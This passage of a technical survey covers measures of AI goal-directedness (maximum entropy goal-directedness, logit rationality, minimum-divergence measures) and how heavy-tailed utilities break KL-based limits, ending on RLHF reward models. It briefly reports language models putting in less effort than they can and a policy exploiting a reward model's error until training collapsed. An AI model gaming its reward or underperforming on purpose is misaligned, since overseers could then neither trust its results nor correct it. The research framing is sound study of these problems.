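
An analyst who has only recorded runs can average over those runs instead of over the policy. This estimate, which MacDermott and colleagues call unbiased, is unbiased only for a fixed $\beta$. Fitting $\beta$ to the same runs biases the score upwards. For example, a mouse that decides whether to approach the cheese by tossing a fair coin gets a positive score over ten tosses unless it approaches exactly five times.

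### Rescaling, limits and causal influence

Doubling the utilities halves the best-fitting $\beta$ and leaves MEG unchanged. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1 instead of refitted, doubling the utilities would change the result. For a mouse that always approaches the cheese, the prediction would improve from an average log-probability of −0.13 to −0.018. For a mouse that approaches it 80% of the time, a gain of 0.17 over random guessing would become a loss of 0.13.

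MEG is never negative, because $\beta$ can always be set to 0, which predicts behaviour exactly as well as a random guess. Its maximum is the sum of $\ln n$ over all the agent's decisions, and a policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal policy.

MEG is also zero if the agent's decisions can't affect the utility. All policies then have the same average utility, and the most random of them is uniform choice. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, question this zero score with a maze that contains no cheese, a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, and a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it turns. Random behaviour is optimal in such cases, so a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

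That is correct, but it doesn't count against MEG as a measure of evidence, since no behaviour in a maze without cheese could show that an agent likes cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that the result for the black hole depends on how one formalises it. But if every action leads to the same utility, every $\beta$ predicts uniform choice, so MEG is zero by definition.

### Why MEG equals a minimum divergence

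For a single decision without observations, MEG has a simple formula. Write $p$ for the agent's choice probabilities, $q$ for the uniform distribution and $p_\beta$ for the logit rule. Since $\ln(p_\beta/q) = \beta u - \ln Z(\beta)$, the gain over a random guess is

$$G(\beta) = \beta\,E_p[u] - \ln Z(\beta)$$

The slope of $\ln Z(\beta)$ is the logit policy's average utility, so

$$\frac{dG}{d\beta} = E_p[u] - E_{p_\beta}[u]$$

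The logit policy's average rises with $\beta$, so this slope falls, and $G$ has a single peak where the two averages are equal. Replacing $E_p[u]$ with $E_{p_\beta}[u]$ at the peak gives

$$\text{MEG}_u(p) = \beta\,E_{p_\beta}[u] - \ln Z(\beta) = D(p_\beta\,\|\,q)$$

MEG is therefore the KL divergence of the fitted Gibbs distribution from uniform choice. The fitted distribution has the smallest divergence of any distribution with the same average utility. So when the agent does better than random choice, MEG agrees with the version of Garrabrant's minimum-divergence measure that puts the default last. The mouse's decision is of this kind if its actions are "approach" and "avoid".

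MEG, which MacDermott and colleagues derived from prediction, thus measures how much random behaviour would have to change to match the agent's average utility. The agent's choices affect the score only through that average. The agent that always picks the middle of three evenly spaced options therefore scores zero on MEG too, although its next choice is certain.

### Decisions in sequence

When an agent makes several decisions, the most random policy with a given average utility has to take later choices into account. MacDermott and colleagues compute it by soft value iteration, an algorithm from Brian Ziebart's work on inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm starts at the last step, where an action's soft value is its expected utility, and works backwards:

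$$Q_t(s,a) = E\!\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(s',a')}\right]$$

Here $U_t$ is the utility received at step $t$, and $s'$ is the next state. At each step, the policy picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_t}$. The logarithm has the same form as the menu value that Pitis derived, and it replaces the value of the best later action used in ordinary planning.

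Suppose a mouse chooses between two rooms, then between two doors. In the left-hand room, one door leads to cheese worth 1 and the other to nothing. In the right-hand room, both doors lead to cheese. Boltzmann rationality values each room by what a perfect mouse would get there, which is the cheese in either case, so it predicts an even split between the rooms for any $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the soft values are $\ln(e+1) = 1.31$ for the left-hand room and $\ln(2e) = 1.69$ for the right-hand room, so the soft-optimal mouse chooses the right-hand room 59% of the time. Without chance events, soft value iteration is equivalent to applying the logit rule to whole routes, and two of the three routes that end in cheese go through the right-hand room.

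To find MEG, the algorithm compares the agent's average utility with that of the soft-optimal policy. It raises $\beta$ if the agent does better, lowers it if the agent does worse, and repeats until the two averages match. This requires trying out policies in the environment, so recordings of the agent's behaviour aren't enough.

### When the utility is unknown

An analyst may suspect that a recommendation system is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. For a mouse that might care about cheese in some way, the class effectively contains three utility functions, which represent preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent.

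The class of utility functions needs limits because, if utility could depend on the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy would get the maximum score, since some utility function ranks exactly those actions highest. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore reveal little. They restrict utility to chosen target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

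The paper also proves that if decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variables, an agent is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. This is because replacing any utility function over the target with its expected value given the intermediate variables produces the same behaviour. An agent with goals for next week therefore also appears goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow, so an analyst doesn't have to wait a week for evidence.

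Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a rival measure that doesn't require choosing a utility function. They compare how likely a policy is to come from near-optimally pursuing a randomly drawn reward function with how likely it is to be picked at random. In practice, they train a classifier to distinguish policies from the two sources. In random ten-state environments, the most useful feature was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state.

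Xu and Rivera tested a language-model version by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, with feedback on either one word fragment per answer or all of them. A classifier using the models' internal activations could distinguish the two kinds of training on a second set of problems. This shows sparse feedback leaves a detectable trace, but it's weak evidence about goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers couldn't identify from the raw weights which task a network had learned.

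### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it an extra square upwards 30% of the time. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

In one experiment, the agent acted at random a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time and otherwise took the best action. The researchers measured MEG for the true reward and for an unknown utility represented by a small neural network.

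| Share of random actions (ε) | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, but the score for the true reward is surprisingly low even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In the other experiment, the optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8.

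The kind of mistakes the agent makes probably explains part of this drop. Under the logit rule, mistakes that lose a lot of utility are much rarer than mistakes that lose little, whereas this agent's random actions don't depend on the loss. For example, an agent that chooses among options worth 0, −1 and −100, and picks at random a tenth of the time, takes the best option 93% of the time and the worst 3% of the time. The logit model matches this agent's average utility only when $\beta$ is so low that the model gives the best option a probability of just 49%. MEG is then 0.29 nats, although the agent's choices diverge from uniform choice by 0.81 nats.

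The other experiment widened the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy's MEG each time. MEG for the true reward was 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the general decline to the task getting easier, which makes success weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. MEG for an unknown utility stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to want only those. With a one-square goal, it was 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward. The best utility function in a class that contains the true reward must predict at least as well as the true reward, so the search probably failed to find the best one. The method guarantees only a lower bound on MEG when the utility is a neural network.

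### Minimisers, large problems and biased agents

A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also has a MEG of 0.19, with a $\beta$ of $-\ln 2$. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because failure this consistent is no more likely than success to be an accident. Language models that kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and got a $\beta$ of zero because the fit excluded negative values, would probably have a high MEG for the same reason. If failure should count against an agent, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when average utility is below that of random choice. This seems better for measuring optimisation strength.

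MEG also grows with the size of the problem. The same 80% mouse scores 0.19 on one run and 1.93 on ten. Dividing by the maximum possible score gives 28% in both cases, but this share would fall if the analyst added decisions that don't matter to the mouse. MEG also depends on how the actions are listed. If there are three ways of avoiding the cheese and the mouse uses each equally often, its score for a single run rises from 0.19 to 0.67, because random choice would now find the cheese only a quarter of the time. The problem of duplicated options recurs here because MEG uses a uniform default.

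MEG can be low for an agent that is consistently biased. Suppose an agent chooses among options worth 0, 9 and 10, and always takes the one worth 9. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable and nearly optimal, but its MEG is only 0.23 nats out of a possible 1.10. The best-fitting logit policy has a $\beta$ of 0.22 and gives the option worth 10 a higher probability than the one the agent always takes. Letting the utility vary would raise the score to the maximum, because the fitted utility would rank the option worth 9 highest. But choices from this menu can't show whether the agent prefers that option or makes a systematic mistake.

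Another remedy is a richer choice rule. Abels and colleagues combine $\beta$ with discounting of the future, planning only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the previous action, and lapses in which the agent chooses at random. A lapse rate of 10% would exactly fit the agent facing the −100 option. Abels and colleagues applied their rule to three open-weight language models playing games about contributing to a common good, preventing a shared loss and managing a resource. The rule predicted new choices better than simpler versions, and when fitted to one game it still had some predictive value in the others.

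The extra parameters make preferences harder to infer, because a low contribution could reflect either little concern for others or short-sighted planning. Abels and colleagues repeated 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times to measure randomness separately. A version of MEG based on such a rule would also need to replace its random-guessing baseline with one that includes the habit of repeating actions. Otherwise, a purely habitual agent could appear goal-directed.

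### Goal-directedness in language models

MEG doesn't separate an agent's pursuit of a goal from its ability to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

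Suppose the mouse can only smell the cheese, its nose is right 80% of the time, and it always follows its nose. Its score on this measure is 1. MEG is 0.19 if the analyst assumes the mouse knows where the cheese is, but reaches its maximum of 0.69 if the analyst treats the smell as the mouse's only information. MEG can allow for limited perception, provided the analyst knows what the agent perceives.

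Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025 on tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy height measurements. They estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took fewer measurements than they did when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Models ranked similarly across tasks, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The method assumes that models use their full abilities on the subtasks. If they don't, it underestimates those abilities and so overestimates the models' goal-directedness.

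Language models' mistakes can also be systematic. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes. When the route required a key to open a door, the model always succeeded. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. A logit policy based only on reaching the goal would assign equal probability to detours of equal length, whether or not they led to the key. Giving the key a small utility would improve the predictions, but it would also represent what may be a habit as a goal.

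Okcu and colleagues looked for the source of such errors in the same model. They used the logit rule to infer from its actions and internal activations how much it valued different positions. The inferred values predicted 29% of new actions when the model had to answer immediately and 45% after it had reasoned. Random guessing among the four possible moves would predict 25%. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway. So a low predictive score can reflect mistaken beliefs, the lack of a goal, or a failure to act on correct information.

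### Predictions outside the observed setting

MEG describes behaviour only in the situations an agent encounters. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if they differ in their first action, because the agent then ends up in different parts of the environment.

Knowing an agent's goal and its behaviour in one environment may not be enough to predict what it does in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments and always tries to maximise patients' health. The analyst wants to know which treatment it will choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. Two causal models fit all the observations but imply different best treatments. The analyst doesn't know which model the AI has learned, so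 can't rule out either treatment, even though the goal is known and $\beta$ is infinite.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found a gap of this kind in language models between choosing outcomes and working for them. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as political policies or saving lives in different countries, and fitted utilities to the choices, assuming normally distributed noise. These utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the best entry would bring about a particular outcome. Blind judges preferred work done for a high-utility outcome to work done for a low-utility one 51.2% of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance. An explicit instruction to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the models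 could have produced better work.

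## Heavy-tailed utilities and the failure of the exponential rule

With infinitely many options, the partition function $Z(\beta)$, the average of $e^{\beta u}$ under the default distribution, can be infinite, and then no Gibbs distribution exists for that $\beta$. This depends on how quickly options become rare as their utility increases, because the exponential gives very good options so much weight. If they become rare too slowly, no Gibbs distribution does better than the default, and measures of optimisation based on Gibbs distributions fail.

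### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how likely its extreme values are. Write $S(x)$ for the default probability that utility exceeds $x$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,S(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail eventually lies above every exponential curve, even one that declines very slowly, and light-tailed if its tail stays below some exponential curve.

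The exponential distribution with rate $r$, for which $S(x) = e^{-rx}$, is light-tailed. With $r = 1$, utility exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and exceeds 20 about once in 485 million. The tail of a normal distribution falls even faster. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, utility exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws and exceeds 10 about once in $10^{23}$.

Pareto distributions have much heavier tails. In the examples below, the Pareto distribution has exponent 2 and minimum 1, so $S(x) = 1/x^2$. On average, utility exceeds 10 once in 100 draws and exceeds 20 once in 400. Doubling the level makes utility a quarter as likely to exceed it, however high the level is. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of utility is normal, is also heavy-tailed.

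Kwa and colleagues note that when two independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution have a large total, usually only one of them is extreme. If two strangers have a combined wealth of a billion pounds, one of them probably owns most of it, whereas if they have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall.

### When the Gibbs distribution exists

$Z(\beta)$ is the integral over utilities $u$ of the default density times $e^{\beta u}$. It is finite if the density falls fast enough to offset the growth of the exponential.

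A normal density falls like $e^{-u^2/2\sigma^2}$. The square eventually outgrows $\beta u$ for any $\beta$, so the Gibbs distribution always exists.

For an exponential distribution with rate $r$, the product is $r\,e^{-(r-\beta)u}$, which has a finite total only if $\beta < r$. The Gibbs distribution is then another exponential distribution, with the lower rate $r - \beta$ and an average utility of

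$$E[u] = \frac{1}{r-\beta}$$

This goes to infinity as $\beta$ approaches $r$. With $r = 1$, average utility is 2 at $\beta = 0.5$, 10 at $\beta = 0.9$ and 100 at $\beta = 0.99$. So $\beta$ stays below $r$ and barely distinguishes agents that do well. The agent that averages 100 has a $\beta$ only 10% higher than the agent that averages 10, but its choices diverge from the default by 94 nats rather than 6.7.

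The Pareto density is $2/u^3$. At $\beta = 0.01$, its product with $e^{\beta u}$ falls from about 2 at $u = 1$ to about $1/700{,}000$ at $u = 300$. It then rises without limit, reaching almost 800 at $u = 3{,}000$. A smaller $\beta$ delays the rise but can't prevent it, so $Z(\beta)$ is infinite at every positive $\beta$. $Z(\beta)$ is also infinite at every positive $\beta$ for the lognormal distribution, whose density falls like $e^{-(\ln u)^2/2\sigma^2}/u$, because $(\ln u)^2$ grows more slowly than $u$.

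Dey and Juneja (2012), in *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures*, found this problem in finance. Analysts sometimes adjust a model of asset returns to match an expert's opinion, such as a higher average return, while changing the model as little as possible. If they measure the change by KL divergence, the solution is normally a Gibbs distribution. Dey and Juneja show that no such solution exists when returns follow a Pareto distribution and the expert expects a higher average. They report the same difficulty for the lognormal distribution and Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails.

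The exponential rule is still well defined for a Pareto default distribution when $\beta$ is negative, because $e^{\beta u}$ then shrinks as utility grows. The rule can therefore describe an agent that does worse than the default but not one that does better.

### Any average at almost no cost

The smallest divergence that achieves a given average utility cannot replace a measure of optimisation based on the Gibbs distribution when the default $Q$ is heavy-tailed and has a finite average. By the first theorem of Kwa and colleagues, for any such $Q$, any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some distribution $P$ has an average above $M$ and a divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ below $\varepsilon$.

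The proof constructs such a distribution. Shift the utility scale so that the default average is zero. Choose a number $c$ larger than the target and a threshold $t$ larger than $c$. Then scale up the probabilities of all utilities above $t$ until they add up to $c/t$, and scale down the rest in proportion.

The utilities above $t$ now have total probability $c/t$ and are all larger than $t$, so they contribute more than $c$ to the average. The others contribute an amount that approaches zero as $t$ grows, because their average approaches the default average. The new average therefore exceeds the target when $t$ is high enough.

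The divergence has one term for each part of the distribution:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \left(1-\tfrac{c}{t}\right)\ln\frac{1-c/t}{1-S(t)} \;+\; \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{S(t)}$$

As $t$ grows, the first term goes to zero, because $c/t$ and $S(t)$ both do. The second term is less than $\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{1}{S(t)}$, because $c/t$ is less than 1. Because the tail is heavy, for any $a > 0$, $S(t)$ is larger than $e^{-at}$ once $t$ is large enough. Then $\ln\frac{1}{S(t)}$ is less than $at$, and the second term is less than $ac$. Since $a$ can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero.

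With the Pareto distribution, average utility is 2 and values above one million have a default probability of one in a trillion. Given that a value is above one million, it averages two million. Moving a probability of 0.00005 onto these values therefore adds about 100 to the average, which rises from 2 to 102. The bound in the proof puts the cost below 0.0014 nats, and the exact figure is about 0.0008. Higher thresholds make the same gain even cheaper:

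| Threshold | Probability moved above it | New average | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 102 | 0.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 102 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 102 | 0.000001 |

An agent with the middle distribution behaves like the default except in one choice in 20,000. Someone who watches it make 1,000 choices has a 95% chance of seeing none of these exceptions. A reply in the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post about the theorem, states that KL divergence "basically does not restrict the expected value of anything heavy-tailed".

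The theorem is about which distributions exist. It doesn't imply that an agent with a high average utility got it from rare extremes, or that a real search process could find options worth a billion. But if a measure is defined as the smallest divergence from the baseline distribution that matches an agent's average, the minimum is taken over all distributions with that average, including those that rely on rare extremes.

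### The limit for light tails

The same construction doesn't work with light tails. For an exponential distribution with rate $r$, $\ln\frac{1}{S(t)}$ equals $rt$, so the number of nats required approaches $rc$ instead of zero. Each unit of gain takes about $r$ nats, which matches the ceiling on $\beta$. For a normal distribution, $\ln\frac{1}{S(t)}$ grows like $t^2/2\sigma^2$, so raising the threshold increases the number of nats required for the same gain.

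According to the second theorem of Kwa and colleagues, no other construction works either if the default is light-tailed. In that case, limiting the divergence also limits average utility, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the permitted divergence approaches zero.

The proof can start from the earlier formula that splits $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ into $D(P\,\|\,p_\beta)$ and $\beta\,E_P[u] - \ln Z(\beta)$, where $p_\beta$ is the Gibbs distribution. The first part is never negative, so dropping it and solving for average utility gives

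$$E_P[u] \;\le\; \frac{D(P\,\|\,Q) + \ln Z(\beta)}{\beta}$$

With a light tail, $Z(\beta)$ is finite for some positive $\beta$, so the right-hand side is finite and bounds average utility. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\ln Z(\beta)/\beta$ approaches the default average. A small enough $\beta$ therefore brings this part of the bound as close to the default average as one likes, and with that $\beta$ fixed, a small enough divergence makes the other part negligible. With a heavy tail, $Z(\beta)$ is infinite for every positive $\beta$, so the inequality places no limit on average utility.

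The largest possible gains over the default average are:

| Divergence | Normal (standard deviation 1) | Exponential (rate 1) | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.14 | 0.15 | no limit |
| 1 nat | 1.4 | 2.1 | no limit |
| 10 nats | 4.5 | 12.6 | no limit |

The normal and exponential distributions have the same standard deviation and allow almost the same gain when the divergence is small. At a divergence of 10 nats, the exponential distribution allows nearly three times as much gain as the normal.

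### The minimum-divergence measure becomes zero

With Pareto utilities, Garrabrant's measure, the smallest divergence that would do at least as well as the agent, is therefore zero for every achievement.

Suppose an agent reliably finds options worth between 100 and 104, with an average of 102. Only about one in 130,000 draws from the default distribution falls in that range, so the agent's choices diverge from the default by 11.8 nats, or 17 bits. But the distributions in the proof reach the same average with a divergence as close to zero as one likes, so all 17 bits are treated as wasted and the agent scores zero. An agent that reliably finds options worth a million also scores zero. Yudkowsky's measure, which uses only the ranking of outcomes, does distinguish the two agents, giving about 13 bits for the first and 40 for the second.

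The interpretations of $\beta$ fail in the same way. $\beta$ is the number of extra nats needed to raise average utility by one unit, and here that number is zero at every level of performance. Ortega and Braun's agent, which loses $1/\beta$ units of utility per nat, has no best choice, because for any $\beta > 0$ it can raise average utility by any amount using arbitrarily few nats.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters here too. These results put the default last, whereas MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel put it first, and their version becomes zero even for normally distributed utility. To raise the average of a standard normal distribution by 1, one can move a probability of 0.01 onto values above 100. The divergence is then about 50 nats with the default last, because such values are almost impossible under the default, but only 0.01 nats with the default first,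 because it then depends mainly on how much probability the ordinary options lose. Moving less probability above a higher threshold brings this second divergence as close to zero as one likes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel avoid this by assuming a finite set of outcomes.

### A thousand options

A finite set of options can't be heavy-tailed by definition, because its utilities have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues treat such a set as "effectively" heavy-tailed if its utilities include large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over their range. $\beta$ and the minimum divergence are well defined for such a set, but they can be very misleading.

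Suppose an agent has 1,000 options. One is worth a million, and the other 999 are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The agent always takes the second-best option, which is worth 1. Only one option is better, so the agent gets 9 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, out of a possible 10.

Random choice, however, finds the best option once in 1,000 attempts and therefore averages about 1,000, so an average of 1 is much worse than chance. The logit rule produces an average of 1 only at a slightly negative $\beta$, about −0.0000076, where it chooses the best option about 2,000 times less often than each of the others and chooses the others almost equally often. The agent scores 0.001 nats out of a possible 6.9 on MEG, MacDermott and colleagues' measure of how well the best-fitting logit policy predicts behaviour.

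A low score is a fair judgement of the agent's performance if it knew about the best option and could have taken it, since it passed up a million for 1. But an agent that avoids the best option and chooses at random among the other 999 also scores 0.001 nats. The measure can barely distinguish the two agents, even though the first can tell an option worth 1 from one worth 0.999 and the second can't tell 1 from 0.

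The score also depends heavily on whether the analyst's list includes the best option. If the list omits it, the first agent always takes the best of the remaining 999 options, so its $\beta$ is infinite and its MEG is 6.9 nats, the maximum. The shorter list describes the agent's situation better if the agent never noticed the option worth a million, but the analyst can't tell from its choices alone whether it did.

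No value of $\beta$ can describe an agent that chooses carefully among ordinary options and sometimes misses an extraordinary one. For the logit rule to pick the best option half the time, $\beta$ has to be about 0.000007, which makes an option worth 1 only 0.0007% more likely to be chosen than one worth 0. A $\beta$ of 50 does produce careful choice among ordinary options, with one worth 1 about 150 times as likely to be chosen as one worth 0.9, but it makes the chance of missing the best option negligible.

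In such a set, $\beta$ measures little more than how often the agent takes the top option. An agent that takes it once in 100 choices and otherwise picks at random from the rest has a positive $\beta$ and a MEG of 0.014 nats. That is 14 times the MEG of the agent that always takes the second-best option.

### Adding options to the menu

The same problem appears with a finite set of options as the set grows. Suppose $N$ options have utilities drawn at random from the default distribution, and an agent chooses among them by the logit rule with a fixed $\beta$. As $N$ grows, does the probability of choosing the best option shrink or approach one?

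Physicists have answered this question for normally distributed utilities with the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1980 as a simple model of a spin glass, a type of disordered magnet. In the model, each state of the magnet has a random energy. Low energy corresponds to high utility, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature.

The number of options with utility near $u$ is roughly proportional to $N e^{-u^2/2\sigma^2}$, and each has a weight of $e^{\beta u}$. The product of the two is largest at $u = \beta\sigma^2$, the average utility of the Gibbs distribution. But the best of $N$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The agent can choose mostly among options near $\beta\sigma^2$ only if the menu includes such options, which requires

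$$\beta < \frac{\sqrt{2\ln N}}{\sigma}$$

Below this threshold, the probability is spread over many options. Above it, the formula would place the probability on options better than any available, so the probability concentrates on the few best ones. Physicists call this freezing or condensation. With $\sigma = 1$, the threshold is 3.7 for a thousand options, 5.3 for a million and 6.4 for a billion. Because the threshold rises with $N$, adding options at a fixed $\beta$ eventually spreads the probability out.

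Above the threshold, probability concentrates on the best option only gradually as $\beta$ increases. For large menus, the chance that two independent choices from the same menu are the same option averages one minus the ratio of the threshold to $\beta$, which is one half when $\beta$ is twice the threshold.

Freezing also occurs in neural networks that use softmax to weight stored items, as language models do in their attention layers. *Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) analyses a layer that stores several noisy copies of each of many patterns and receives a new noisy copy as input. At moderate values of $\beta$, the layer averages the stored copies of the right pattern and recovers the original, which isn't stored. Above the freezing threshold, it puts most of its weight on the closest stored copy and roughly reproduces it, including its noise. This concentration isn't always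 harmful, since Alemanno found the best accuracy above the threshold on standard sets of images of handwritten digits and clothing.

The threshold depends on the assumption that the utilities are fixed in advance. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (Gao, Yang and Chen, 2026) studies a model of repeated attention in which each item moves towards the items it gives weight to, which changes the scores for the next round. Concentration then begins at a value of $\beta$ that stays finite however large the number of items $N$ is, whereas with fixed scores the required value would grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N}$.

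With Pareto utilities, the best option takes over at any positive $\beta$ if the menu is long enough. The best of $N$ draws grows roughly like $\sqrt{N}$, and so does its lead over the second-best. Here is the probability of choosing the best option on a typical menu:

| Number of options | Normal utilities (σ = 1), β = 1 | Pareto utilities, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.27% | 91% |
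| 1,000,000 | 0.008% | over 99.99% |

With $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, the Pareto agent would seem to barely care about quality when choosing from 1,000 options, but would seem like an almost perfect maximiser when choosing from a million.

When $Z(\beta)$ is infinite, any finite sample still gives a finite estimate of it, but a larger sample will give a completely different one. For Pareto utilities at $\beta = 0.1$, the average of $e^{\beta u}$ over the menu is about 1.3 on a typical menu of 1,000 options, 18 on one of 10,000 and $10^{46}$ on one of a million. For normal utilities at $\beta = 1$, where $Z(\beta)$ is finite, the average settles at about 1.65 as options are added.

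The exponential distribution lies between these cases. If utility has an exponential distribution with rate $r$, then $e^{\beta u}$ has a Pareto distribution with exponent $r/\beta$. When $\beta$ exceeds $r$, this exponent is below 1, so its mean is infinite and the few largest terms make up a substantial share of the sum, however many options there are. The threshold is therefore $\beta = r$ for menus of every size, which is also the value at which the Gibbs distribution stops existing.

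The random energy model behaves similarly when $\beta$ is above its threshold. *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models* (2024) shows that, up to a scale factor, the partition function is then a sum of independent heavy-tailed variables, with exponent equal to the threshold divided by $\beta$. So even normal utilities produce heavy-tailed weights once $\beta$ is large enough for the size of the menu. Pareto utilities are more extreme. The chance that $e^{\beta u}$ exceeds a large number $y$ is $\beta^2/(\ln y)^2$, which falls more slowly than any power of $y$, so a single option eventually outweighs all the others combined.

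### Whether real utilities are bounded

Many utilities have an obvious maximum. For example, a chess player's expected score can't exceed 1. When utility has a maximum, $Z(\beta)$ is finite for every $\beta$, so the Gibbs distribution exists and the second theorem applies. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded score prevents the failure they describe.

This solves the problem if the maximum is not far above ordinary values, but otherwise the results depend on its exact value. Dey and Juneja cut off a Pareto distribution at a maximum value and ask which Gibbs distribution raises the average to a given level. They prove that as the maximum rises, both $\beta$ and the divergence go to zero.

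For the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, raising the average from 2 to 102 gives:

| Maximum utility | β | Divergence (nats) | β if the maximum counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 1.2 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000021 | 0.0020 | 21 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000000028 | 0.0000027 | 28 |

The agent that reliably finds options worth between 100 and 104 never takes an option near any of these maximum values, and the three defaults are almost identical except for events rarer than one in a million. Yet its score by the minimum-divergence measure falls from 1.2 nats to almost nothing as the analyst assumes a higher maximum. The last column follows the convention of scaling utilities to span one unit, which fixes the scale but makes the two measures disagree. As the maximum rises, $\beta$ doubles, which suggests a more rational agent, while the divergence falls, which suggests an agent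 that hardly optimises at all.

The fitted distribution also describes this agent poorly. With a maximum utility of one million, it predicts that the agent will behave like the default in nearly every choice and pick an option worth close to a million about once in 10,000 choices. Bounding the utility guarantees that a best-fitting $\beta$ exists, but the fit can still be poor.

An analyst could impose a lower maximum, or compress the scale so that extreme values count for less. Kwa and colleagues consider this harmless in some cases, such as training programs to play Atari games, where researchers often limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. But if the extreme values are real, compressing them changes what counts as good performance. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to account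 for the largest gains and losses.

Utility may still have a lighter tail than money, because an extra pound matters less to someone who is already rich. But the risk aversion that Goeree and colleagues estimated in laboratory games, with utility equal to money raised to the power 0.57, is too weak to change the conclusion. If money follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, utility follows one with exponent 3.5, which is still heavy-tailed. With logarithmic utility, the tail becomes exponential with rate 2, so the Gibbs distribution exists, but only for $\beta$ below 2.

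## Reward models with heavy-tailed errors

Heavy tails are a practical concern when developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy reward, meaning a measurable stand-in for a response's true utility. It contains errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score apologies highly. The language model kept exploiting this error until training collapsed.

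To limit such exploitation, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's starting policy $\pi_0$. If $R$ is the proxy reward, the objective is

$$E_\pi[R] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

This is Ortega and Braun's objective with the starting policy as the default, so the ideal result is a Gibbs distribution, in which each response $y$ has probability

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)}$$

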